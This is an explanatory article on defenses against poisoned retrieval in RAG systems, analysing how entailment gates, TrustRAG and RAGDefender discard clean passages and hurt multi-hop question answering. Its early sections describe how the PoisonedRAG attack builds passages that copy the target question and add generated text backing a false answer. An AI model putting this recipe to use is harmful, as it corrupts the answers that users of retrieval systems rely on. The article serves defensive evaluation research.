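# How defenses against poisoned retrieval remove clean evidence, and what this costs on multi-hop questions

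## Filters on retrieved passages and questions that need several of them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after reading passages that a search has found in a collection of texts. Without RAG, the model can draw only on its training data, which stop at a cutoff date, and it sometimes makes up facts. Web search products such as Google's AI Overviews use RAG, and so do chatbots that answer from a company's own documents. An attacker who can write into the collection can influence the answers, so many proposed defenses delete suspicious passages before the model reads them. They also delete clean passages, which matters more when a question needs several facts that appear once each than when it needs a single fact that many passages repeat.

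### From the corpus to the answer

A RAG system has three parts: a corpus (the collection of texts), a retriever and a generator (the language model). Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defenses, write the process in two steps. First, an encoder $E$ turns the question $q$ and every passage $D_i$ of the corpus $D$ into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another. A similarity function $\sigma$ compares each passage's vector with the question's, and the retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, the "top-k":

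$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k \{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}$$

The generator $F$ then receives the question, the retrieved passages and an instruction prompt $P$, and produces the answer $y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$. The number of retrieved passages, $k$, is usually small, often five or ten from a corpus of millions. In this standard form, the retriever compares each passage with the question but not with other passages, so it cannot detect when two passages are useful only together.

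A poisoned passage is one that an attacker has put into the corpus to change the answer. The attacker might edit a Wikipedia page, publish a website that the system's crawler will collect, or work inside the company that owns the corpus. The passage does harm only if the retriever picks it and the generator bases its answer on it.

Most of the test data in this field derive from one attack, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which was built around those two requirements. The attacker picks a target question and a false answer, and cannot see the corpus or query the generator. The first half of each poisoned passage makes the retriever pick it. In the basic version, this half is a copy of the target question, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. The second half is a text of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supports the false answer. For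 the question of who runs OpenAI, it might describe how Tim Cook left Apple to become its chief executive. The attacker gives this text to a language model as its only context and rewrites it until the model returns the false answer, which took fewer than three tries on average. Zou and colleagues planted five such passages for each of 100 questions per dataset and let the retriever return five. With Google's PaLM 2 as generator, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions (a set of mostly single-fact search queries) and 99% of those from HotpotQA (a set of questions that need two passages). Before the attack, it had answered 70% and 80% of them correctly, respectively.

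On HotpotQA, the five poisoned passages filled all five retrieval slots, so the generator received no clean passages and a filter would have had none to remove. To measure the harm a filter does by removing clean passages, a tester has to retrieve more passages, plant fewer poisoned ones, or run the filter without an attack. Later attacks tend to use fewer poisoned passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), for example, limits the attacker to one poisoned text per question.

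The defenses discussed here filter the top-k passages after the retriever returns them and before the generator reads them. Filters look for different signs of attack, so they mistake different clean passages for poisoned ones. When a filter removes a passage, the prompt usually doesn't indicate the removal, and the generator answers from whatever is left.

### A question with its answer two steps away

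Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more passages. An often-used example from HotpotQA concerns the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell", and asks which government post she held. The passage on the film names its star, Shirley Temple, and the passage on Temple lists her posts, including the answer, Chief of Protocol of the United States. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) uses this example to introduce its experiments.

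This is a bridge question, meaning that the first fact reveals the entity that the second fact is about. The film's passage is the bridge passage and Temple's is the answer passage. The question names the film and the character, but Temple's passage mentions neither. Someone who read only the question and Temple's passage would have little reason to keep the passage.

*Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) prints all ten passages that HotpotQA supplies with this question. Two are supporting passages, which hold facts needed for the answer. The other eight are distractors, which cover related topics but don't help. They describe a radio series and a television series called "Meet Corliss Archer", a voice actress who played the same character on radio, a film editor, and several government offices, including the village accountant of the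 Indian subcontinent. One distractor comes close to being useful because it describes "A Kiss for Corliss", a sequel to "Kiss and Tell" that also starred Temple. A reader who had lost the bridge passage could still guess the actress from it, but only the other supporting passage gives her government posts.

Comparison questions, by contrast, name both entities and ask how they compare, as in "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" The answer still needs two passages, but the question names the subject of each. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, shows how much this helps a search. It reports F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. When the system was given the ten passages, it scored 59 on bridge questions and 55 on comparison questions. When it had to find its own passages in Wikipedia,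 its score fell to 30 on bridge questions but only to 51 on comparison questions. That experiment involved no filter, and its retriever matched words rather than vectors. Still, a filter that judges passages by their similarity to the question will have the same difficulty with bridge questions when it sorts the passages that were retrieved.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose an attacker gets two poisoned passages into the set of ten retrieved for the Shirley Temple question, displacing the passages on the film editor and the village accountant. The other eight are clean, meaning that the attacker did not write or alter them, whether or not they help answer the question. A filter then removes one poisoned passage, the article on the Lord High Treasurer, and the article on Shirley Temple.

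The false-positive rate is the share of clean passages that the filter removes, here 2 of 8, or 25%. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that it lets through, here 1 of 2, or 50%. Most filters score passages and remove those beyond a threshold, so users can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A stricter threshold might also remove the second poisoned passage and two more clean ones, for a miss rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 50%. A filter's operating point is the threshold in use and the two error rates it produces.

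A filter's miss rate means little without its false-positive rate at the same operating point, because a filter that removes every passage has a miss rate of zero. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses against RAG poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the operating point in use.

Some filters judge the retrieved set as a whole, so it is useful to measure their set-level false-positive rate, which is the share of wholly clean sets that the filter flags or removes anything from. This rate can be far higher than the rate per passage. If a filter removes each clean passage with probability 10%, independently of the rest, it leaves a set of ten untouched only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time, so its set-level rate is about 65%. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so one paper's passage rate cannot be meaningfully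 compared with another paper's set rate.

Two further measures concern the answers. Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly with the defense running and no attack present. Subtracting it from the system's accuracy with no defense gives the accuracy lost to the filter in ordinary use. Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. This rate depends somewhat on how success is judged. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the output contained the false answer as a string. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the judge and, in its own set-up, measured the basic PoisonedRAG attack at 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on HotpotQA, well below the original figures.

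In the example, a single pass of the filter puts both measures at risk because it leaves one poisoned passage in the prompt and removes the only passage with the true answer. The false-positive rate does not reflect the loss of the answer, since it counts the Lord High Treasurer and Shirley Temple passages as one error each, although removing the first does no harm.

### Three datasets

Researchers mostly study such questions on three public datasets, all built from Wikipedia.

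| Dataset | Questions | Supporting passages per question | Distractors per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 2 | 8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 192,606 | 2, or 4 for bridge-comparison questions | 8, or 6 |
| MuSiQue | about 25,000 | 2 to 4 | 16 to 18 |

To build HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that needed both. Roughly 80% are bridge questions and 20% are comparison questions, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). Yang and colleagues then found eight distractor paragraphs for each question through a word-matching search, using the question as the query. The distractors therefore share wording with the question, but the passage containing the answer may not.

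Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated 2WikiMultihopQA from templates and Wikidata, a database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, and described it in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. For bridge questions, they required that the first passage mention the linking entity but not the answer, which blocks the simplest shortcut of finding the answer in that passage alone. About a fifth of the dataset is bridge-comparison questions, such as which of two films has the older director. These need four passages, one for each film and one for each director.

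MuSiQue is the strictest of the three. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) objected that a reader can answer many HotpotQA questions without making both hops. One question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of "Armageddon in Retrospect". The passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer without finding out who wrote "Armageddon in Retrospect". Trivedi and colleagues joined single-hop questions into chains of two to four, and kept a join only if a strong model failed on the later question with the earlier answer masked. One four-hop chain runs from the woman who brought Louis XVI style to court (Marie Antoinette) to her mother (Maria Theresa), to the city where the mother died (Vienna), to the year Napoleon occupied it (1805). Each question comes with 20 passages, including one supporting passage for each hop. *ConRAG*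 (2026) reports that the validation set holds 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions.

Any evidence a filter removes adds to the difficulty of long chains, which are hard even when nothing is missing. Meng and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model from Google every supporting passage and no distractors, all in English, and its F1 was 56 on two-hop questions, 49 on three-hop questions and 41 on four-hop questions.

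### Repeated facts and chains of facts

We can calculate how false positives affect the two kinds of question. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, and suppose for now that the filter errs on each clean passage independently.

Take first a question that needs one fact, which appears in $m$ of the retrieved passages. The fact is lost only if the filter removes all $m$ of them, which happens with probability $f^m$. It survives with probability

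$$1 - f^m$$

Now take a question that needs $h$ facts, each of which appears in a single passage. The filter must spare every one of the $h$ passages, and the chain survives with probability

$$(1 - f)^h$$

When a filter removes a fifth of all clean passages ($f = 0.2$), a fact that appears five times survives 99.97% of the time. A two-hop chain survives 64% of the time, a three-hop chain 51% and a four-hop chain 41%. The filter can therefore look almost harmless on questions with plenty of repetition, even though it breaks most four-hop chains. The published filters that Kumar and Sahaym ran had false-positive rates between 0.3% and 42%, so 20% is a reasonable assumption. To keep 95% of four-hop chains whole, a filter would need a rate of about 1.3%.

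If each of the $h$ facts appears in $m$ passages, the two formulas combine into $(1 - f^m)^h$. A second copy of every fact raises a four-hop chain's chance of surviving from 41% to 85%. Multi-hop questions are thus vulnerable more because they lack spare copies than because they have many hops. The standard datasets have few spare copies, since they provide one supporting passage per hop.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that repetition protects answers, but their evidence concerns poisoning rather than filters. They added texts to the corpus that contained the correct answers and were close in meaning to the target questions. The success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA, partly because the new texts crowded poisoned passages out of the top-k.

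A model may still answer correctly when a supporting passage is missing, because it remembers the fact from training or finds a shortcut, as in the example of Vonnegut, who wrote "Armageddon in Retrospect". Meng and colleagues took 3,417 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and discarded every one that their models could answer with at least one supporting passage missing, which left 1,312. The formula $(1 - f)^h$ gives the chance that the evidence stays complete, but accuracy will often fall by less than that suggests.

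Real errors are not independent either. Copies of a fact tend to resemble one another, so a filter that flags one copy is likely to flag the rest. In the extreme case, it keeps or removes all five together, and the fact survives 80% of the time instead of 99.97%. For chains, dependence can help or hurt. A four-hop chain also survives 80% of the time if the filter always keeps or removes the supporting passages together, but only 20% of the time if it never removes more than one of them.

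The assumption that $f$ is the same for every clean passage is probably the weakest. If a filter removed only the Shirley Temple passage from the ten clean passages, its false-positive rate would be 10%, but the evidence for the answer would be lost. Removing three distractors instead would raise the rate to 30% and lose no evidence. A chain depends on the false-positive rate for its supporting passages, which can be higher than the average over all clean passages, particularly if the filter treats as a sign of attack something that answer passages tend to share.

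## Scoring each passage against the whole question

Bridge questions do not name the subject of their answer passages, so we should expect a filter that checks every passage against the question to score those passages low. Kumar (2026), in the August preprint *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured how much this happens with one common kind of filter. His experiments have no attacker and use only clean passages, so they show the loss of good evidence separately from any benefit of removing poison.

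### How the gate decides

Two earlier systems, CRAG and Self-RAG, also judge passages one at a time, to catch a retriever's mistakes. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes CRAG, which pairs the question with each retrieved passage and uses a small trained model to score each pair for relevance. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, CRAG cuts the retrieved passages into strips of a few sentences and discards the strips that score badly. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web instead. Otherwise, it filters the strips and also searches the web. Yan and colleagues tested CRAG on four datasets, none of them multi-hop.

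*Self-RAG* (2023) trains the generator to grade its own work by writing special tokens. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the generator drafts one response per retrieved passage, then grades the passage for relevance and the draft for support and usefulness. *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies the same idea with a filter that prompts a language model to judge whether a passage holds a "clear and unambiguous answer" to the question, and labels the passage useful or useless.

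Kumar's gate works in three steps:

1. A set of rules turns the question into a statement that leaves the answer vague. "Who directed Inception?" becomes "a person directed Inception".
2. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies, contradicts or leaves open another, reads a single passage and gives the probability that it implies the statement.
3. The gate drops the passage if this probability is below a threshold.

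In symbols, the score of passage $c$ for question $q$ is

$$s_{\mathrm{ent}}(q, c) = P(\text{entail} \mid c, \mathcal{H}(q))$$

where $\mathcal{H}(q)$ is the statement made from the question. The wording of the statement matters. Entailment models learn from pairs of claims about the world, so a statement about the passage itself, such as "this text contains information about the director of Inception", is unlike anything in their training. Kumar found that with such statements the model merely detects whether the passage is on topic.

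He also ran an "oracle" version, which puts the correct answer into the statement ("Christopher Nolan directed Inception"). This shows how well the gate could do if the first step were perfect, but nobody could deploy it, since a system that knew the answer would not need to retrieve anything. Only the version with the vague statement is deployable, so the two sets of figures need to be kept separate.

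The gate checks whether a passage supports some answer but cannot check whether that answer is true. A PoisonedRAG passage is written to support a false answer, so it would probably pass.

### Telling supporting passages from distractors

Kumar sampled 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. He scored every candidate passage that the datasets supply (10 per question for the first two, 20 for MuSiQue), which gave 20,000 question-passage pairs. For a single-hop comparison, he used 300 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which one Wikipedia paragraph holds the whole answer. Each question had nine distractors from the same article.

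He measures AUC, which here is the probability that a random supporting passage scores higher than a random distractor. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. AUC does not depend on a threshold. The table also gives the AUC of plain embedding similarity, which compares the question and passage vectors much as a retriever does.

| Dataset | Entailment, deployable | Entailment, given the answer | Embedding similarity |
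|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.887 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.523 | 0.614 | 0.807 |
| MuSiQue | 0.560 | 0.632 | 0.762 |
| SQuAD (single-hop) | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.933 |

On SQuAD, the gate's score is about as good as embedding similarity. On the multi-hop datasets it is far worse, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it is barely better than chance. Even when the gate is given the answer, it never does better than 0.67. A system that already ranks its passages by similarity would gain little from adding this check, and would lose evidence by acting on it.

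The preprint's abstract compares the deployable multi-hop figures with the oracle's figure for SQuAD, 0.951. The deployable SQuAD figure is 0.927, which makes the contrast only slightly smaller. SQuAD is also a generous comparison because its supporting paragraph is guaranteed to contain the answer. Kumar concedes that realistic single-hop retrieval is harder and puts its true figure between 0.664 and 0.951.

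A third score, which compared grammatical roles such as subject and object between question and passage, reached only 0.620 on HotpotQA.

### Answer passages score lowest

An average over all supporting passages does not show which of them the gate would remove. Kumar therefore split the supporting passages into those that contain the answer string and those that do not. In a bridge question, these are usually the answer passage and the bridge passage. He enlarged the HotpotQA sample to 700 questions for this test and measured how well each kind of passage stands out from the distractors.

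| Questions (number) | Embedding: without answer | Embedding: with answer | Entailment: without answer | Entailment: with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA bridge (543) | 0.927 | 0.796 | 0.695 | 0.605 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA compositional (189) | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.658 | 0.469 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA inference (54) | 0.972 | 0.683 | 0.594 | 0.465 |
| HotpotQA comparison (157) | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.513 | 0.616 |
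| 2WikiMultihopQA comparison (138) | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.493 | 0.695 |

Compositional and inference questions are also bridge questions, since both require identifying the second entity through the first. In all three bridge rows, every score separates bridge passages from distractors better than it separates answer passages from them. An embedding AUC of 0.708 means that, on average, about two of a question's eight distractors would outscore its answer passage. The entailment AUCs of 0.469 and 0.465 are below chance, so a gate that removed the lowest-scoring passages first would tend to remove the answer passage before a typical distractor.

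The gap in embedding similarity disappears on comparison questions, which name both entities. The bridge rows use the same models and passage source, so this is good evidence that the gap comes from what the question names. The gap is probably wider on HotpotQA, whose distractors share words with the question, but a real retriever returns such distractors too.

The evidence that a score favours one kind of passage is weaker for entailment than for embeddings. Kumar writes that all his scores favour the passage that the question names. But when he pools each dataset's questions, the deployable entailment score favours bridge passages only on HotpotQA (0.655 against 0.635). It favours answer passages on 2WikiMultihopQA (0.548 against 0.507) and MuSiQue (0.590 against 0.541). He attributes the 2WikiMultihopQA result to the dataset's many comparison questions, on which entailment strongly favours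 answer passages. This can't explain the MuSiQue result, because MuSiQue's questions are chains. Longer chains have middle passages that contain neither the answer nor anything the question names, and these may lower the figure for bridge passages there, but the preprint does not separate them from other bridge passages.

If each extra hop takes the evidence further from the question's wording, scores should fall as chains lengthen. On MuSiQue, the AUC of embedding similarity fell from 0.819 on two-hop questions to 0.677 on four-hop questions, and the drop is well outside the margins of error. The AUC of the deployable entailment score fell from 0.590 to 0.542, but its margins overlap, and Kumar claims no decline for it. It had little room to fall, since 0.5 is chance level. The embedding result fits a remark in *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA*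 (2026) that the last hop's passage is the hardest to retrieve on MuSiQue.

CRAG's scoring model may have the same bias. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a model's output. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 when the model was given Feilden's Wikipedia article and lowered it by 0.280 when the model was given an irrelevant text about mitochondria. Yalavarthi concludes that the model mostly matches names and does little to judge meaning.

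An answer passage without any name from the question would then score badly. The bridge passage could also cause CRAG to skip its web search, since one high score is enough, and CRAG might then discard the strips with the answer. But Yalavarthi examined only nine cases, all single-hop, and neither he nor Yan and colleagues tried CRAG on multi-hop questions.

### One passage as a premise

According to Kumar, the entailment scores are low because a single passage is rarely enough to imply a multi-hop answer. An entailment model estimates whether the premise alone implies the statement. The passage on Shirley Temple implies that she held government posts, but it takes both that passage and the one on the film to imply that the woman who played Corliss Archer held one. A model that gives Temple's passage a low probability is correct that the premise is incomplete, but the gate's designer treated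 incomplete passages as useless.

If this is right, a better entailment model would not help, because a perfect one would reject both passages of every true bridge question. Kumar tested models of different sizes with the oracle statement on 200 pairs. A model with 44 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.590, the 184-million one used elsewhere reached 0.668, and one with 435 million reached 0.543. The sample is too small to show that larger models do worse, but the results give no sign that they do better.

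If this explanation is right, the score should also recover once the model sees both supporting passages. Kumar joined the two into one premise, kept the oracle statement, and compared the result with other pairs of passages from HotpotQA. The AUC rose from 0.664 for single passages to 0.881 for pairs, and the average entailment probability rose from 0.103 for one supporting passage to 0.560 for both. The recovery doesn't depend on knowing the answer, since the AUC with the deployable statement and pairs drawn from the top five retrieved passages was 0.811, against 0.620 for single passages.

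Longer premises might simply score higher, so he compared pairs of different make-up on 200 questions:

| Premise | Average length in words | Average entailment probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both supporting passages | 148 | 0.540 |
| One supporting passage and one distractor | 172 | 0.127 |
| Two distractors | 198 | 0.025 |

The shortest premises scored highest, which rules out length as the explanation. Half of the evidence scored less than a quarter as high as the full evidence. This test does not rule out that the model simply gives higher scores to premises that share more words with the statement, since the two supporting passages together contain the question's names and the answer, and no other pair reliably does. Under either explanation, a supporting passage scores low on its own, so the distinction makes no practical difference to anyone running the gate.

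Word overlap can't be the full explanation, however. The oracle statement and the answer passage both contain the answer, so overlap should give that passage a clear advantage over the bridge passage. But on HotpotQA, the answer passage was only slightly easier to tell apart from distractors than the bridge passage was (0.681 against 0.652, with overlapping margins of error). The advantage was larger on MuSiQue (0.688 against 0.597).

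The idea that entailment models fit multi-hop questions badly predates RAG filters. Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks*, pointed out that these models are trained on pairs of single sentences, while a multi-hop answer depends on several sentences. Their system estimated how important each sentence was and then combined the evidence, and it outperformed models trained only on the target datasets. *From Ranking to Selection* (2025) similarly argues that ranking passages by scoring each one separately works for single-hop questions but ignores how passages depend on one another.

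Many HotpotQA questions have shortcuts, so Kumar overstates a little when he writes that multi-hop questions are built to need more than one passage. *Leveraging Spreading Activation for Improved Document Retrieval in Knowledge-Graph-Based RAG Systems* (2025) leaves HotpotQA out of its tests for this reason. The shortcuts might also be one reason the deployable gate did better on HotpotQA than on the other multi-hop datasets.

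### Changing the threshold

Setting a lenient threshold saves little of the evidence. Kumar varied the threshold on HotpotQA from 0.10 to 0.75. Even at 0.10, the loosest setting, only 16.1% of answer passages got through. Raising it to 0.75 removed only another 2.7% of the distractors and another 4.0% of the supporting passages, because nearly all the scores lie close to zero.

The loosest setting removed about 83% of all supporting passages. If the errors were independent, the filter would keep both passages a two-hop question needs about $0.17^2 \approx 3\%$ of the time. The gate in the end-to-end runs let through more supporting passages, between 35% and 46%, perhaps because it kept the best passage when none reached the threshold. On all three datasets, answers were still less accurate than with no filter.

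A threshold below 0.10 would keep more evidence, but the sweep does not cover that range. The AUC, which covers every threshold, is a stronger reason to doubt that any would work. It is only 0.643, so a threshold low enough to keep most supporting passages would also keep most distractors, and the gate would have almost no effect.

Kumar found the gap in embedding similarity between bridge and answer passages with all three embedding models he tried. On 200 HotpotQA questions, it ranged from 0.107 to 0.150. It moved by at most 0.007 when he changed the rule for deciding whether a passage contains the answer.

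All his rules compare strings, so they would count a passage that mentions the answer without stating the needed fact. Such passages may not be rare. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, traced failures to individual reasoning steps. In nearly half of those failures, the system had retrieved the needed passage but could not extract the fact from it.

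### Results from other researchers

Kumar is an independent researcher working alone, and his paper is a preprint. The entailment models he used all belong to one family and have at most 435 million parameters. He has published his code and the scores for every question, and the computing for the whole study cost under fifteen dollars, so others could easily repeat it. Until they do, the best check is older work with different models.

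In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues built an entailment filter on a different, 407-million-parameter model. Their system wrote two answers to every question, one with retrieved text and one from the generator's memory. It used the first only if the filter estimated at least a 0.5 probability that the retrieved text implied the answer. The table shows the system's scores with Google's top result as the retrieved text (exact match for Natural Questions, F1 for 2WikiMultihopQA).

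| Dataset | No retrieval | Retrieval, no filter | Retrieval with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single-hop) | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 |

The filter kept about three-quarters of the benefit of retrieval on single-hop questions but only a third of it on multi-hop ones. The entailment probability was below one-third for 33% of the Natural Questions cases and for 83% of the 2WikiMultihopQA cases. Retrieval still improved the answers in that 83%, so the filter was discarding useful text. With a second retriever, the filter again left the Natural Questions score unchanged and lowered the 2WikiMultihopQA score by six points. The filter did help when Yoran and colleagues replaced the retrieved text with random passages. The unfiltered score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell to 27.0, and the filter brought it back to 32.0.

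These results confirm Kumar's contrast between single-hop and multi-hop questions, but they fit his explanation less well. Yoran and colleagues' system broke each multi-hop question into steps, and the filter checked each step's answer against all the retrieved evidence together. The filter was still far too strict, even though no passage had to be enough to support an answer by itself.

Part of the reason is that every step had to pass, so a small error rate per step added up over the chain. The entailment model also made mistakes. Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases from each dataset in which the entailment probability was low but retrieval had led to the right answer. In about half of them, the text did imply what the system had written. Insufficient premises are therefore probably one of several causes of the losses.

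The clearest challenge to Kumar comes from a much larger model. *BridgeRAG* (Bacellar, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter language model to score 20 candidate passages per question and kept the best five. When the model was given only the question and the candidate, the top five contained 80.9% of the supporting passages on two-hop MuSiQue questions and 94.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Adding the bridge passage raised these figures to 81.5% and 95.3%. The MuSiQue gain could be due to chance, and the 2WikiMultihopQA gain came almost entirely from bridge-comparison questions, with almost none on the compositional questions where Kumar's answer passages fared so badly.

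Some of this strength comes from the set-up. Bacellar found the candidates with queries that a model wrote after reading the bridge passage, so much of the second hop was done before scoring began. A model of that size may also have memorized who played Corliss Archer and supplied the missing premise itself. His system also ranks passages, so it keeps a low-scoring supporting passage as long as fifteen others score lower, whereas a gate with a fixed threshold would delete it.

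Size can't be the only difference, because small models also do better when trained for the task. Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, trained DeBERTa-v3-base, the same base model as Kumar's main entailment model, to score passages singly, using each dataset's labels for supporting passages. They compared it with a system that scores whole sets of passages. The set scorer led to more correct answers in all six combinations of dataset and retriever, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also trained a model to filter retrieved text and reported better answers, including on multi-hop questions.

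These more successful scorers all estimate whether a passage is useful for the question. Half of a chain can be useful even though it can't imply the answer. Kumar's case is therefore strong against gates that require a single passage to imply the answer, but much weaker against per-passage scoring in general. The bias towards passages that the question names seems to remain with these scorers, though. Song and Lee found that their set scorer's lead over the single-passage scorer tended to grow as fewer of the supporting passages were directly linked to the question.

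## Removing passages that resemble one another: TrustRAG and RAGDefender

An attacker writes a poisoned passage to match the question, so comparing it with the question is unlikely to expose it. Two defenses, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, compare the retrieved passages with one another and remove those that are most alike. This works well against the original PoisonedRAG attack, but it can also remove clean passages that resemble one another.

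### Why near-duplicates suggest an attack

PoisonedRAG's five passages per question come from one language model, support the same false answer and open with a copy of the question, so an encoder places them close together. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), which introduced RAGDefender, measured this on MS MARCO, a dataset of search-engine questions and web passages. Cosine similarity averaged 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between clean ones, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and values near 0 mean they are unrelated.

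That gap is large, but an average over clean pairs does not show how often a few clean passages are nearly identical. A search for a well-known fact may return several passages that state it in very similar words, or several pieces of one long article.

The signal also needs more than one poisoned passage. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) plotted the passage vectors for a Natural Questions example with one to five poisoned passages. Three or more formed a separate cluster, but a single one lay among the clean passages.

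### TrustRAG's first stage

TrustRAG works in two stages, and only the first looks for near-duplicates:

1. An encoder turns each retrieved passage into a vector.
2. The k-means algorithm divides the vectors into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its passages, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
3. The filter treats a cluster as suspect if its members are very similar.
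4. Before deleting a suspect cluster, the filter checks its wording with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the overlap is low, the cluster stays.

Kumar and Sahaym list two fixed cutoffs for this stage, 0.88 and 0.25. The 0.88 cutoff is presumably for vector similarity and the 0.25 cutoff for word overlap, since separately written passages rarely share 88% of their wording.

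K-means returns two clusters even when no passages are poisoned, so these cutoffs must keep the filter from deleting clean passages. Zhou and colleagues added the wording check to handle sets with a single poisoned passage. They found that without it, the filter deleted the tighter cluster, which could include clean passages.

In the second stage, the generator writes out its internal knowledge about the question and compares this with the remaining passages. It drops passages that conflict or seem irrelevant, then answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable. This stage can't restore a deleted passage, but it can sometimes supply the missing fact from the generator's internal knowledge.

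### RAGDefender's two routines

RAGDefender estimates how many retrieved passages are poisoned, then deletes that many. It makes this estimate differently for single-hop and multi-hop questions.

For single-hop questions, it splits the $n$ passages into two clusters by starting with each passage on its own and repeatedly merging the closest groups. It then picks the five most prominent terms in the set using TF-IDF, a weight that rises with a word's frequency in a passage and falls with the number of passages that contain the word. Let $N_{\text{TF-IDF}}$ be the number of passages that contain more than half of these terms, and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller cluster. The estimated number of poisoned passages is

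$$N_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} n_{\min} & \text{if } N_{\text{TF-IDF}} \le n/2 \\ n - n_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If most passages share the prominent terms, the routine assumes that the larger cluster is the attack. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller one is.

Neither cluster can be empty, so the estimate always lies between 1 and $n - 1$. By this formula, the routine deletes at least one passage from every set, so its set-level false-positive rate on clean sets would be 100%. It also keeps at least one passage, even if every passage in the set is poisoned. Kim and colleagues rule out a fully poisoned set by assuming that the retriever always returns at least one clean passage.

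For multi-hop questions, they expected clean passages to come from varied sources and to be too scattered for clustering. The second routine therefore computes each passage's mean and median similarity to the others, $s_i^{\text{mean}}$ and $s_i^{\text{median}}$. It counts the passages that exceed the overall mean $\bar{s}$ and the overall median $\tilde{s}$:

$$N_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(s_i^{\text{mean}} > \bar{s}) \cdot I(s_i^{\text{median}} > \tilde{s})$$

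Here $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The paper defines $\tilde{s}$ as the median of the passages' medians, so no more than half of the passages can exceed it. The worked example in Kim and colleagues' slides instead uses the median over all pairs, which allows a higher count.

Both routines choose which passages to delete in the same way. A group of $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages contains $\binom{N_{\text{adv}}}{2}$ pairs, so RAGDefender selects that many of the most similar pairs in the set, or one pair if that number is zero. It scores each passage by summing the squared similarities of the selected pairs that include it, then deletes the $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages with the highest scores.

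Unlike TrustRAG, the multi-hop routine has no fixed cutoff. It compares the passages only with the average of their set, and even in a clean set, some passages will usually be more alike than the rest.

### Clean passages mistaken for the attack

The slides introduce retrieval with three clean passages that all say Paris is the capital of France. Suppose the prominent terms are "Paris", "capital" and "France". All three passages contain them, so the single-hop routine treats the larger cluster as the attack. Three passages can only split into clusters of two and one, so the routine deletes two clean passages. The remaining passage still has the answer, so an accuracy test would not reveal the loss.

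Multi-hop questions have fewer passages that repeat the same evidence. The table below lists five of the clean passages for the Shirley Temple question, with invented similarities.

| Passage | Film | Sequel | Radio series | Temple | Village accountant | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, "Kiss and Tell" | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.60 |
| Sequel, "A Kiss for Corliss" | 0.80 | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
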